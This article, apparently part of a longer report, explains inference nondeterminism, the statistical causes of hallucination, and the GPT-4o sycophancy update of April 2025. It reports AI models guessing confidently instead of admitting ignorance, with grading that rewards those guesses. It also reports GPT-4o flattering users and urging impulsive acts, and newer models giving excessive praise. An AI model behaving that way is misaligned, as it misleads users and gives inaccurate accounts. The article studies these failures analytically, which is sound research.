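This is only an illustration. Near-ties depend on what the model is writing, so a long stretch of routine text could contain none, and then several could occur close together. The model was also processing fixed passages, so a flip at one position couldn't affect the next, whereas in a generated answer it would.

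The rate also depends heavily on the set-up. The 62 flips occurred in FP16, a 16-bit format more precise than BF16. In BF16, the same model flipped at 320 of 32,640 positions, and by the same formula, the chance of a flip in 500 tokens would be 99%. But when Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested a version of the model on passages of exactly 512 tokens, the batch had no effect, apparently because the kernels used the same order for every batch size. Testing only that length would therefore miss the problem.

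Their test on generated answers is closer to ordinary use. They trained a version of the model on school mathematics and had it answer 256 questions, with answers averaging 119 tokens. In BF16, 53.8% of the answers differed between a solo run and a batch of 32. They counted 197 mismatched tokens in about 30,000, or roughly 0.65% per token. If mismatches are independent, about 54% of 119-token answers should differ, which is close to the measured rate. The match may be partly luck, since they tested only one small model and one type of question.

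Reasoning models write much longer answers, so their answers have more opportunities to diverge. Yuan and colleagues gave the same problems to four models on 12 server set-ups that varied in processor type, processor count and batch size. With greedy decoding, more than 90% of one reasoning model's answers to 500 mathematics problems diverged between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

The scores changed far less than the texts. On those 500 problems, the reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about one percentage point across the 12 set-ups. On a harder competition with 30 problems, the standard deviation was nine points. Each problem there is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers can move the score a lot. If a researcher runs a small test once and reports a three-point improvement, that improvement could have come from a different batch size.

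### What repeatability costs

Batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order for any batch size, remove the cause of the variation. They are slower because the order that suits a large batch leaves cores idle in a small one. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS later measured an average slowdown of about 34% with its two fastest deterministic set-ups. It recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

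Higher precision doesn't change the order of operations, but it makes the rounding errors smaller. FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues store the model's parameters in 16 bits and convert them to FP32 just before each calculation. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

Selective verification saves computation by using the slow, repeatable calculation only where the chosen token could flip. *MarginGate* (2026) describes a system that accepts a token when the top two logits are far apart and recomputes the step when they are close. According to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, the system had to recompute 18.56% of steps to make an 8-billion-parameter model's answers fully repeatable. Their own much smaller model would have needed this for 8% of steps.

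Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tried retraining the model to have fewer near-ties by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the gap between the top two logits was below a chosen margin. The penalty raises the logit of whichever token the model already prefers, right or wrong. An earlier version raised the correct token's logit instead, which often moved a token from third or seventh place to just around the top token's level and created new near-ties.

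| Remedy | Variation that remained | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | None in 1,000 runs | 34% slower on average in LMSYS's tests |
| FP32 | 2.2% of answers diverged | About twice the memory and time |
| Selective verification | None in the tested answers | A second calculation for 8% to 18.6% of steps |
| Retraining | 38.1% of answers diverged, down from 53.8% | 2.9 percentage points of accuracy |

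The rows come from different models and tests, so the comparison is rough. FP32 also had the hardest test, because Yuan and colleagues changed the processors as well as the batch. Retraining still looks like the weakest option. It reduced flips by 35% but couldn't rule them out, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers switched from mathematics to programming questions. Batch-invariant kernels are the most convincing remedy for anyone who needs identical text, because they don't require guessing which steps are at risk.

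Even these kernels guarantee identical results only on the same hardware and software. The answer can still change if a company moves the request to a different type of processor or updates the model.

Repeatability is also useful in training. When a model learns from ratings of its own answers, one program often generates the answers while another updates the parameters, and the two can calculate slightly different probabilities. In one experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, this mismatch made the model's scores collapse partway through training. Making both programs calculate identical numbers prevented the collapse, as did a standard statistical correction.

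### Faults that look like ordinary variation

Variation between runs makes faults harder to notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The worse answers came from broken components, so they don't count as unintended outcomes of ordinary use, but users had no good way to tell them from normal variation.

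Starting August 5, one bug sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

Another bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer. A third bug sometimes excluded the most probable token. Whether it did so depended on the batch size and on unrelated details, such as which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

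The third bug originated in rounding. In 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that their software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, because two parts of the calculation used different precisions and ranked different tokens first. They added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix the underlying problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate error in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens.

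Anthropic writes that the early complaints were "difficult to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback". Suppose, for example, that 5% of a chatbot's answers are normally bad, and that a fault doubles that rate for the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, the overall rate rises to 5.04%. The company would have to check more than four million answers from before the fault and as many from after it to detect that rise reliably. If the fault affects 16% of requests, the overall rate rises to 5.8%, and about 12,500 answers from each period would be enough.

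Anthropic's tests also missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, especially when users hadn't reported them. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the servers customers use.

Anthropic also said it never lowers the quality of its models when demand is high. This is compatible with Thinking Machines Lab's finding that a server's load changes its answers, because a different answer isn't necessarily a worse one. Studies disagree on whether larger batches increase the variation. Fu and colleagues found that they do, Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64.

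### When variation is useful

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that developers should measure and control variation instead of trying to eliminate it. One reason they give is that a developer can sample several answers to a problem and take the most common one. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote over five independent runs is right about 68% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong. At 40% accuracy per run, the vote is right only 32% of the time, and voting would not have corrected the hypotheses that ChatGPT got wrong all ten times.

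Disagreement between runs can also be a sign that the model is unsure, so Cicek and colleagues recommend asking important questions more than once. In their 2025 results, this would have flagged up to 13.2% of the hypotheses as doubtful but missed the 13.9% that the model got wrong every time.

Joshi and colleagues' other main argument is that testing a model with a single greedy answer shows only one of its possible answers. If a product samples its answers, and 5% of its answers to some request are dangerous, a greedy test may never produce a dangerous one. Twenty sampled answers would include at least one about 64% of the time.

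These are good arguments against testing or using a model with greedy decoding alone, but not against batch-invariant kernels, which remove rounding effects without requiring anyone to give up sampling. With SGLang's seeds, a developer can request 20 answers with 20 different seeds, get the full variety of sampling, and reproduce any one of them later. Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish deliberate sampling from variation caused by the server, so their claim that "deterministic inference kills" a model's abilities goes too far.

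A user might want any of three kinds of stability: identical text, the same proportions of different answers over many runs, or the same meaning. The Feynman answers first differ at the 103rd token, but the two versions of his birthplace agree in meaning. An engineer trying to reproduce a bug may need identical text, while a customer asking about a refund mostly needs the same decision each time, however the chatbot words it.

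### Repeatable but hard to predict

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, so yesterday's answer predicts today's answer to an identical request. Many requests are new, however, and determinism alone doesn't make the answers to those predictable.

A deterministic system can still be hard to predict. For example, a hash function, which programmers use to protect passwords, turns any text into a string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one, which nobody can predict without running the function. Language models are much less erratic, but a small change of wording can still change their answers. Joshi and colleagues report that models which looked perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed on paraphrases. A deterministic server would repeat each of those failures exactly,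 but it wouldn't help anyone predict them.

A system can also be predictable without being repeatable. Nobody can foresee a single roll of a fair die, but 6,000 rolls will give close to 1,000 sixes. Similarly, someone who knows a chatbot's error rate can estimate about how many answers in a large batch will be wrong, but not which ones.

Repeatability makes failures easier to study, although it doesn't correct them. An engineer can rerun a request that produced a bad answer, change one thing and see whether the answer improves, without wondering whether a different batch caused the change.

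## Why well-trained models still state falsehoods

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of their colleague Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1. All three were wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. Random sampling can explain why the dates differed, but not why the model gave a date instead of declining to answer.

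A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two causes. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, leads to some false statements even if the text contains none. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests reward guessing.

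### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues start with a base model, the model produced by pretraining, and assume that all its training text is true. This assumption favors the model, because real text contains many mistakes that a model can copy. If a model still makes errors after training on text without mistakes, bad data can't be the whole explanation.

A model can avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything or by only repeating sentences from its training text. But either model would be bad at predicting new text, which is what pretraining optimizes for. This leaves open whether a model that predicts text well must make mistakes.

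Kalai and colleagues' first premise is that generating valid text is at least as hard as judging whether text is valid. A model that generates text gives every possible statement a probability, so anyone can use it to judge validity by accepting the statements whose probability is above some cut-off. If these judgements are poor, the model must also be poor at generating valid text.

To test the judge, they imagine a pile of statements. Half are true ones, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are plausible false ones picked at random. The result is an inequality:

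$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that a statement generated by the model is false.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the pile that the judge gets wrong. The letters stand for "is it valid".
- $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that are plausible at all. The cut-off is $1/|E|$.
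- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates statements above the cut-off and how often those same statements occur in real text.

The proof has two cases, one for each kind of mistake the judge can make. First, suppose the judge accepts some false statements. Each has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model generates them at least as often as they turn up in a random draw of false statements. Second, suppose the judge rejects some true statements that are common in real text. If the model is calibrated, the share of its output below the cut-off is about the same as the share of real text below it. But each valid statement below the cut-off has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so their total probability is at most $|V|/|E|$, and the rest of the output below the cut-off must be false. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake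 affects only half of the pile.

Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small because it adjusts the model to lower its loss. If a model generated high-probability statements too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up would lower that loss.

### Birthdays and other facts without a pattern

The second premise is that some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn English spelling from many words and then judge whether a word it has rarely seen is spelled correctly, but learning a million people's birthdays doesn't help it predict the next person's. Each person's birthday has one right answer and, ignoring leap years, 364 wrong ones.

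Suppose people ask a base model for birthdays, and that the training text answers such questions with a date every time. The model has learned the dates for 80% of the questions. The other 20% concern people whose birthdays never appeared, and the best it can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date for these people, including the right one. It therefore gets 20% of the true half of the pile wrong, or 10% of the whole pile. The model is calibrated, because 80% of its output and 80% of real text lie above the cut-off. The inequality gives

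$$\text{err} \geq 2 \times 10\% - \frac{1}{364} - 0 \approx 19.7\%$$

The actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, so in this case the bound is almost exact.

A developer can estimate the share of birthdays missing from the text with a method that Alan Turing devised. The fraction of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people who appear only once, the next mention has roughly a 20% chance of being of somebody new. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

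The model may well have memorised the birthdays of the people who appear once, so the errors needn't concern them. The number of these people is used to estimate how many others never appear. The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If the other 800 mentions cover only 100 people, two-thirds of the 300 people appear once, but the estimate is still 20%.

The formal theorem subtracts a few corrections from the minimum error rate, and these matter for small datasets. With 100 million training examples, they reduce a minimum of 20% to about 18%. With 10,000, they are so large that the theorem gives no minimum at all. The theorem also assumes that users ask about the same mix of people as appears in the training text. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong, because these facts appear often in that text. A genealogist who asks only about obscure ancestors should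 expect a far higher error rate than the average.

Models can also get a question wrong when it contains all the information needed to answer it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten separate trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. They attribute this kind of error to a model poorly suited to the task. A better model corrects it, but no model can work out an unpublished birthday.

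The inequality is more useful as an explanation than as a forecast. It gives no useful bound for true-or-false questions, which have only one wrong answer and so make $|V|/|E|$ at least 1. Those questions need a separate theorem. The judge's error rate is also hard to control in an experiment, so *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), an empirical study by Miao and Kearns, concentrates on facts seen once, because researchers can count them and change their number in the training data.

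### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore averages 0.3 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining, and guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were 1%.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$, deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, and stating the rule in the question. Answering then beats abstaining only when the chance of being right is above $t$. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, compared with 0 for abstaining.

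| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The 2025 paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, which would make guessing worthwhile from 67% confidence. The version that *Nature* published in 2026 gives the correct penalty of 3.

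OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the research, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. If correct answers earn a point and wrong answers carry no penalty, o4-mini scores slightly higher, although it made almost three times as many errors. If each wrong answer loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Under that penalty, even gpt-5-thinking-mini would have done better to abstain on every question, because it gave more wrong answers than right ones.

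Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

A leaderboard doesn't change a model's parameters, so the argument must also explain how test scores affect behaviour. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by their scores. Scoring can also affect behaviour during training. When a checker scores the answers, as described earlier, an honest "I don't know" gets the same 0 as a false answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the summary of a talk by Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, states that this kind of scoring destroys calibration and encourages confident guesses.

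Both routes are plausible, but nobody has shown how much of a real chatbot's hallucination comes from them. The SimpleQA comparison doesn't show this either, because the two models differ in many ways. It is also evidence against a strong version of the claim, since OpenAI released a model that abstained half the time while the leaderboards still rewarded guessing.

The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions normally, then again with a check in which it wrote two independent answers, judged whether they agreed, and abstained if they didn't. With the check, the models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, so a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would give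 them lower scores.

The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question and repeated the comparison. The check now improved every model's score at every penalty. Improving the score at zero penalty required a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though each question stated the penalty for a mistake.

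The experiment is good evidence that the scoring rule determines whether a safety measure looks like an improvement. It doesn't test whether developers would train different models if leaderboards changed. The negative scores suggest that stating the penalty is not enough, at least for models trained under the old incentives.

### Models that abstain, search or check

People use chatbots rather than base models, so it matters whether the bound still applies after a developer trains the model further, connects it to a search engine or allows it to answer "I don't know".

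The inequality formally applies to a model that abstains, but it no longer implies that the model must make errors. If the earlier birthday model says "I don't know" to the 20% of questions it can't answer, all of its output is above the cut-off, but only 80% of real text is, because real text includes the dates the model leaves out. The miscalibration $\delta$ therefore rises from 0 to 20% and cancels the 20% from the judge's mistakes. The lower bound on the error rate and the error rate itself both fall to zero.

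Here, "miscalibrated" means only that the model's output no longer resembles its training text, which is not necessarily a defect. For example, a model that declines to answer exactly the questions it would get wrong is miscalibrated but very reliable.

Adding more "I don't know" replies to the training text is only a partial fix. If half of the birthday replies in the text were abstentions, the estimated share of missing facts would halve, and so would the floor on the error rate. But the model would learn to abstain about half the time, rather than specifically on the questions it can't answer.

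Search weakens the second premise instead. Once the software puts a page with Kalai's birthday into the context, the fact is no longer arbitrary, because the model only has to copy the date. Kalai and colleagues agree that search reduces hallucinations, but point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. Search may also do little to prevent models from miscounting letters.

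Checks such as the two-answer comparison work best on pure guesses. Two random dates match only once in 365 times, so the check would catch nearly all invented birthdays like those DeepSeek-V3 produced. It fails when a model gives the same wrong answer each time, as ChatGPT sometimes did in the study of repeated prompts.

Later training can break the assumption that $\delta$ is small. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning, the training on ratings. The effect depends on how the model is trained. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports a test in which models answered each trivia question ten times and researchers compared the consistency of the answers with their accuracy. Calibration improved in reasoning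 models trained first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, but got worse in models that had only one of the two.

Losing calibration removes the lower bound on a model's error rate, but doesn't by itself reduce errors. For example, a model that states one wrong birthday with complete confidence is miscalibrated. To reduce errors, developers have to move the model away from its training text by making it abstain when it would otherwise be wrong.

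### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The claim that language models will always hallucinate rests on two different theorems. Kalai and Vempala proved the statistical one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). They showed that a calibrated model hallucinates at roughly the rate at which facts are missing from its training data. Their argument is the birthday argument without questions or abstentions. They also noted that developers were already using later training to reduce hallucination, which made models less calibrated.

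Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, conclude that giving up calibration doesn't stop a model from stating falsehoods as long as it "innovates", meaning it gives some probability to statements outside its training data. They keep two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, that true statements are rare among all possible ones and that every statement missing from the data is equally likely to be true. Suppose that one in 1,000 unseen statements is true and that a model makes unseen statements 10% of the time. On average, 9.99% of its output will then be false, however well or badly calibrated it is. Collecting more data doesn't help unless the model also innovates less.

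Das and Srivastava's result depends mostly on its assumption about unseen statements. The assumption suits birthdays but not arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can be far more likely than chance to give the right answer to a sum it never saw. A model could also avoid innovating by repeating what it has learned and otherwise using an "I don't know" from its training text. The result therefore shows that miscalibration alone is not enough to prevent falsehoods, but it leaves abstention available.

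The other theorem, published by Xu and colleagues in 2024, is about the limits of what computers can do. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a slightly stronger version. The proof numbers every possible language model and every possible question, then defines the truth so that model 1's answer is wrong on every question, model 2's answer is wrong from question 2 onwards, and so on. Each question rules out only finitely many answers, so some acceptable answer always remains. Yet every model is wrong on infinitely many questions, whatever its training data.

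Suzuki and colleagues reply that an infinite number of questions can have a tiny total probability. If users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, a model that fails on every question after the 20th still fails less than once in a million requests. They prove that, with enough good training data, a suitable program can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, even if the correct answers are as difficult as those in Xu and colleagues' theorem.

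The program in the proof memorises questions and answers, and returns nothing when a question is new. It would need an impractically large amount of data. With an alphabet of 30 characters there are about 3.5 × 10<sup>29</sup> possible strings of 20 characters, and the program must have seen nearly all the short strings. Suzuki and colleagues don't recommend this method. They use it to show, successfully, that the computability theorem can't explain the hallucinations people meet in practice, but they haven't shown that a real developer can make the hallucination rate negligible.

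Their result also does not contradict Kalai and Vempala's, which applies when the training data leave out part of what users will ask about, as real training data always do. Calibrated base models will therefore make some false statements about arbitrary facts, but a finished product need not. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but few people would want to use it because it can answer so little. Developers have to decide how many right answers to give up to avoid wrong ones.

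### How often current models guess

Better reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will decline more questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that in 2024, without web browsing, the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more questions than gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o. But a year later, the reasoning model o4-mini declined only 1%.

More recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it by the same amount, and abstaining leaves it unchanged. In November 2025 the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

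The October 2026 results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* are much better. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The change in the test doesn't explain the improvement, because version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Memorised questions probably don't explain it either. Artificial Analysis (2025) had published 600 of the original questions, but when version 1.1 came out, 86 models did about equally well on the public and private questions.

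A model can score higher by knowing more or by guessing less, and for some models the published figures are enough to separate the two. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right, the highest of any model, so its score of 46 means it got about 22% wrong. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the calculation uses the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis defines this as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all. The table also includes GPT-5.5, whose earlier results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* come from the easier version of the test.

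| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning (older test) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | −54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum reasoning | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high reasoning | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 |

Based on rounded published scores, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining on about 86% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1 and about 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Some models have become much better at abstaining, but the most accurate one still guesses on most of the questions it can't answer.

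A low hallucination rate isn't enough to make a model useful. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in October 2026, at 4%, but it wasn't in the top three on the main score, which implies that it got fewer than half of the questions right. In an earlier table from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest rate, at 1%, which means it declined or only partly answered 99% of the questions it didn't get right.

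These questions are hard and specialised, so the percentages are more useful for choosing between models than for estimating errors in ordinary use. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, Claude Fable 5.1 scores about nine points higher than Gemini 4 Carbon. The ranking reverses once the harm of a wrong answer is a little more than half the benefit of a right one, and for most questions about law or health the harm is surely greater than that.

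## When the objective or the data do not settle the behaviour wanted

Right-or-wrong grading encourages models to guess because the score doesn't account for the harm of a wrong answer. Such a score is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of what they want. A system can also learn unwanted behaviour because of underspecification, where many models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently on other data. A system that worked well for its developers can go wrong after a distribution shift, a difference between the data they built it on and the data it receives in use.

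Suppose a developer wants a spam filter to block unsolicited email and trains it on messages that people marked as spam. Many people also mark newsletters that they signed up for and got tired of, so the filter learns to block newsletters too. The marks are a proxy for "unsolicited", and collecting more of them would only make the filter better at spotting newsletters people are tired of.

Suppose that every spam message in the training data mentions an invoice and comes from a newly registered web address, while the wanted messages do neither. A filter that relies on the word "invoice" gets the same score as one that relies on the address. The data don't favour either filter, a problem called underspecification, so the developer may get one or the other depending on the arbitrary starting values of the parameters.

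If an accounting firm installs the filter, half its mail may be genuine invoices, which is a distribution shift. The filter that relies on the word will junk them, but the one that relies on the address won't. Underspecification and shift often appear together because new conditions reveal differences that the developer's tests couldn't. They still need different remedies. The developer could have fixed the underspecification by adding a few genuine invoices to the training data, without knowing anything about the accounting firm.

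### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so this was an unintended outcome by the developer's own standard.

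OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals. These measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

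OpenAI hasn't published the weights of these signals, but an example with invented numbers can show how the problem could arise. Suppose a user asks whether their café plan is sound. The primary signal scores a frank answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of the primary signal | Total for the frank answer | Total for the flattering answer |
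|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.825 | 0.750 |
| 65% | 0.795 | 0.770 |
| 55% | 0.765 | 0.790 |

If one change to the training lowers the primary signal's weight from 75% to 65%, the frank answer still scores higher than the flattering one. A second change of the same size would also look harmless if engineers tested it separately. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, so training makes it more probable. This fits OpenAI's account, in which each change had looked beneficial individually.

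The tests before launch didn't reveal the problem. The update did well on OpenAI's standard question sets, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small number of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't explicitly call it sycophantic, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the update because of the trial users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

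The trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same evidence as the training. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should also get them in a trial, whether or not its answers are good for users. The expert testers used a different standard, so their unease, though vague, was more useful evidence than it seemed.

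The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday OpenAI could see the behaviour was wrong. That night it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy, but people can stay satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that confirms their mistakes. In a later explanation, published on May 2, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when trial users liked the model. It also planned to announce even subtle updates and to let some users volunteer to try new versions early.

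### Flattery in newer models

Flattery persisted in 2026. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) found excessive praise in 15.1% of GPT-5.4's responses, 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 32.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. These percentages cover only newer models, so they don't show how much OpenAI's product has improved since April 2025.

The researchers judged whether praise was excessive by comparing the praise in a response with the amount warranted by the quality of the user's contribution and how well someone like that user would normally do. "Great job" suits a five-year-old who solves a simple arithmetic problem, but is excessive for an engineer who does the same. This method matched human labels much better than prompting GPT-5.4 for a judgement.

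The rate of excessive praise depended heavily on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 0.3% of responses on chemistry and 1.3% on economics, but in 41.9% on moral reasoning. GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% on moral reasoning. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister should therefore expect far more flattery than the overall rates suggest, and someone revising for a chemistry exam may see almost none.

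Any such figure depends partly on the taste of the people who set the standard. Vennemeyer and colleagues asked two teachers, each with more than 30 years' experience, to label responses without special training. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the teachers scored 0.58 with each other and an average of 0.45 with the researchers. This is enough agreement to show that other people recognise excessive praise, but too little for a difference of two or three points between models to mean much.

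Tests for other forms of sycophancy have similar problems. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that models' scores change substantially when users phrase a claim as a question instead of an assertion. It also cites a warning that researchers often use automated judges without checking whether people would call the same answers sycophantic.

### How far ratings explain sycophancy

OpenAI's account fits a common theory that models become sycophantic because people prefer agreeable answers and developers train on those preferences. Newer evidence suggests this is only part of the explanation.

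Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on copies of three small open models saved at each stage of training and released by their developers. This gave nine comparisons. Training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and example answers, every sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its value afterwards.

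No single training stage explains all of the sycophancy results. The largest increase in agreement with users' opinions between consecutive later stages came after preference training. OLMo 3 agreed 81.8% of the time after that training and 93.5% of the time in its final version, which had an extra stage of training on answers that software can check. On a different test, two of the three models became less likely at almost every stage to abandon a correct answer when the user objected.

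People's preferences are also less one-sided than the theory suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of answers that people had compared. In a collection from Anthropic, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other 35.5% of the time, less agreeable 24.9% of the time, and equally agreeable the rest of the time. In a collection called Community Alignment, the first two figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Some of the preference for agreeable answers is harmless, because an answer should agree with a user who is right.

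The exception matters for the GPT-4o case. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. Community Alignment's annotators, whom researchers recruited in five countries for a study of diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also come from ordinary users of an open product, so they may resemble Chatbot Arena's votes more than the recruited annotators' choices.

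OpenAI's explanation is therefore plausible for its own update, even if preferences aren't the main source of sycophancy in general. A model could already tend to agree with users before it is trained on their ratings, and a badly weighted signal could strengthen that tendency. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

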